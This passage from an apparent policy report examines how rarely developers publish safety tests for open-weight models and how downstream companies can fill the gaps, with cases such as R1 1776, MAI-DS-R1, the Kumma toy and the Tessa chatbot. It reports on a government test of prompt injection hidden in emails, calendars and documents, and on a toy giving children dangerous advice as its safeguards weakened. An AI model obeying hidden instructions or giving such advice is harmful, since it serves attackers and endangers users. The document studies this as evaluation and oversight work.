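Downstream companies can't pass on test results they never received. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. For 22 of those, the result came out after launch, so a company that started building on the model straight away wouldn't have had it. SemiAnalysis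 found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

The nine developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open-weight models are popular starting points for other companies. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how widely companies and developers worldwide have adopted Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot made the base model for Cursor's Composer 2. Moonshot's own agent tied for last in the agent index, with information for only one of eight safety entries.

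The 3.6% figure probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Developers often release a model in several sizes and versions, and users may learn something about the others from a test of one. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results. Without the same count for American and European developers, it is hard to say how unusual the Chinese ones are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed two American companies, Meta and xAI, in the same group as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, well behind the top three. It found major gaps in how the whole group disclosed its risk assessments.

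Some tests that seem to be missing may also have been done but not published. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any safety testing before it released its V3.2 model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. The institute withheld the models' names from most of the results it reported. From those results, a downstream company can learn that some models did badly, but not whether it is using one of them. In 2026 the institute invited companies to submit models for a new round of tests, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

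Outside testers fill some of the gaps in what developers report. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and noted that the developer had reported no results on agent security. The centre therefore tested whether instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents could make the model carry out an attacker's task. For each kind of task and hiding place, it picked whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on one set of examples, then measured how often that attack succeeded on another set. This is closer to what a real attacker would do than averaging over all 31, since an attacker has no reason to use the weak ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading American models in capability but much further behind in safety.

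A company further down the chain can also pay for tests. Ubicloud, which rents out computing power, commissioned the security firm Superagent to examine three open-weight models and published the report as *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Every company that uses those models can use the same study, which makes it a cheap substitute when the original developer hasn't published a report.

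Larkfield can make up for some missing reports by measuring the base model's refusals itself. But if neither the developer nor an outside tester has published anything about pathogens, Larkfield will have to leave questions about them unanswered.

### Companies that published their tests

Two companies that modified DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, published evaluations. Both wanted to undo the model's refusal to discuss topics politically sensitive in China.

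Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released its version, R1 1776, in February 2025. Human experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Human reviewers and language models then judged the new version on more than 1,000 examples, and the company checked that its scores in maths and reasoning had stayed about the same. These were sensible tests of whether the training had worked. But the announcement gave no before-and-after results for requests about weapons or crime, which the model might also have become less likely to refuse.

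Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, followed in April 2025. Its training data included about 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety and appropriate refusals. Microsoft compared the model with DeepSeek's original and Perplexity's version on general benchmarks, on blocked topics in 11 languages, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of the prompts about blocked topics, about as many as Perplexity's version, and produced less harmful content than the other two.

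Microsoft's evaluation is close to what Hacker and Holweg would ask of a modifier. It includes the base model, tests the intended change, and looks for damage to capabilities and safeguards. However, Microsoft wrote and graded the test of its own product. The report shows that a modifier can do this work with downloaded weights, but Microsoft is one of the largest technology companies in the world, and a retailer could not be expected to do it on the same scale.

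Quantising a model can also be enough to make a published result stop applying. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) later tested a smaller version of Perplexity's R1 1776, with 70 billion parameters. At full precision it was free of the old censorship, but a quantised copy again gave some refusals and answers in line with the Chinese government's position. Many companies quantise a model before deploying it and would not think of this as a modification, but they should run their tests on the quantised copy.

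Cursor has published its Composer models' scores on coding tasks, but it does not seem to have published safety tests for any of them. It may well have run such tests privately. The lack of published tests matters more than it would for a lightly tuned chatbot, because Cursor did most of Composer 2's training itself and the model can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Even if Moonshot had published many tests of the base model, they would be a poor guide to how Composer 2 behaves after so much further training. Programmers could reasonably want to know how often it deletes something it was told to leave alone, or follows instructions hidden in a file it downloaded.

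These companies differ for commercial reasons. Perplexity and Microsoft had deliberately changed their models' refusals, so testing refusals also showed that the product worked. Cursor sells a tool for writing software, and publishing a refusal rate would win it few customers. Voluntary disclosure will probably remain best where the results help sell the model.

### Two products that failed

Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and a few other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The bear told the testers where to find knives and pills, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Its safeguards became less reliable as conversations grew longer. After the group published its findings in November 2025, FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI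 suspended the company's access to its models. FoloToy put Kumma back on sale about a week later, saying it had reviewed the toy and strengthened its safeguards.

FoloToy seems to have been an integrator, since there is no sign that it changed GPT-4o's weights. OpenAI publishes more about its safety tests than most developers, so better documentation from OpenAI might not have prevented this. OpenAI had tested a general assistant, and telling an adult where people usually keep matches is harmless. Only FoloToy knew that its users would be small children. FoloToy's tests before launch are not publicly known, but testing single questions might have missed the worst answers, which came up in conversations lasting ten minutes or more. An employee who spent an afternoon talking to the toy as a six-year-old might would have had a good chance of finding them.

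A change to a product can make good evidence about it obsolete, as an older case shows. Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered on its website. Researchers had designed it to give only answers that people had written in advance, and tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Women who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

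In 2023 users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and regular weighing, which is dangerous advice for someone with an eating disorder. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Wells, NPR, 2023) reported that Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a feature in 2022 that used generative AI to answer questions. The charity said it had not known about the change. It took Tessa down within a day or so of the complaints becoming public.

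The trial was much more rigorous than anything most companies do, but it tested the system before the upgrade, which made it a different product. Neither the charity nor the researchers repeated the test afterward, because the change wasn't their decision. A contract requiring Cass to announce every change to the system, and to rerun a few dozen conversations about dieting before making it, would probably have been enough.

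### Tracing harm to a modification

Kumma and Tessa are well known because they failed. A toy that changes the subject when a child asks about knives doesn't make the news, so a list of known failures can't show how often modified products go wrong. The consumer group's test is somewhat better evidence than a news report, because the group chose the toys before it knew how they would behave. But it tested only a few toys, and Kumma was the worst of them.

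Neither case involved fine-tuning, as far as anyone knows. The experiments found that fine-tuning often weakens refusals by accident, but there seems to be no well-documented case in which a company's ordinary fine-tuning did this and someone was hurt as a result. The nearest example Williams and colleagues found involves image generators. People have modified models such as Stable Diffusion in ways that make more realistic deepfakes possible, and there are many reports of fake pornographic images of real people. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that modified models produced some of these images, but do not know which. Even if they did, many of those modifications would have been deliberate, so these cases would provide little evidence about accidents.

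One explanation for the lack of cases is that accidental damage seldom matters in practice. This could well be true of the damage to Larkfield's refusals, since criminals have easier ways to get help. It is less convincing for a model that screens loan applicants, like the credit-risk assistant Seth and colleagues trained, because ordinary users would get the biased answers without asking for anything unusual.

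The other explanation is that such harm occurs and nobody traces it. A rejected loan applicant sees only the decision and perhaps the lender's name. To connect the decision to fine-tuning, someone would need to learn that the lender used a language model, identify the base model, obtain both versions, and run the same application through each. The lender could make this comparison in a few minutes if it had kept the base model, but it has little reason to do so and even less to publish the result. An incident report that named the base model and listed the company's changes would at least give an investigator somewhere to start.
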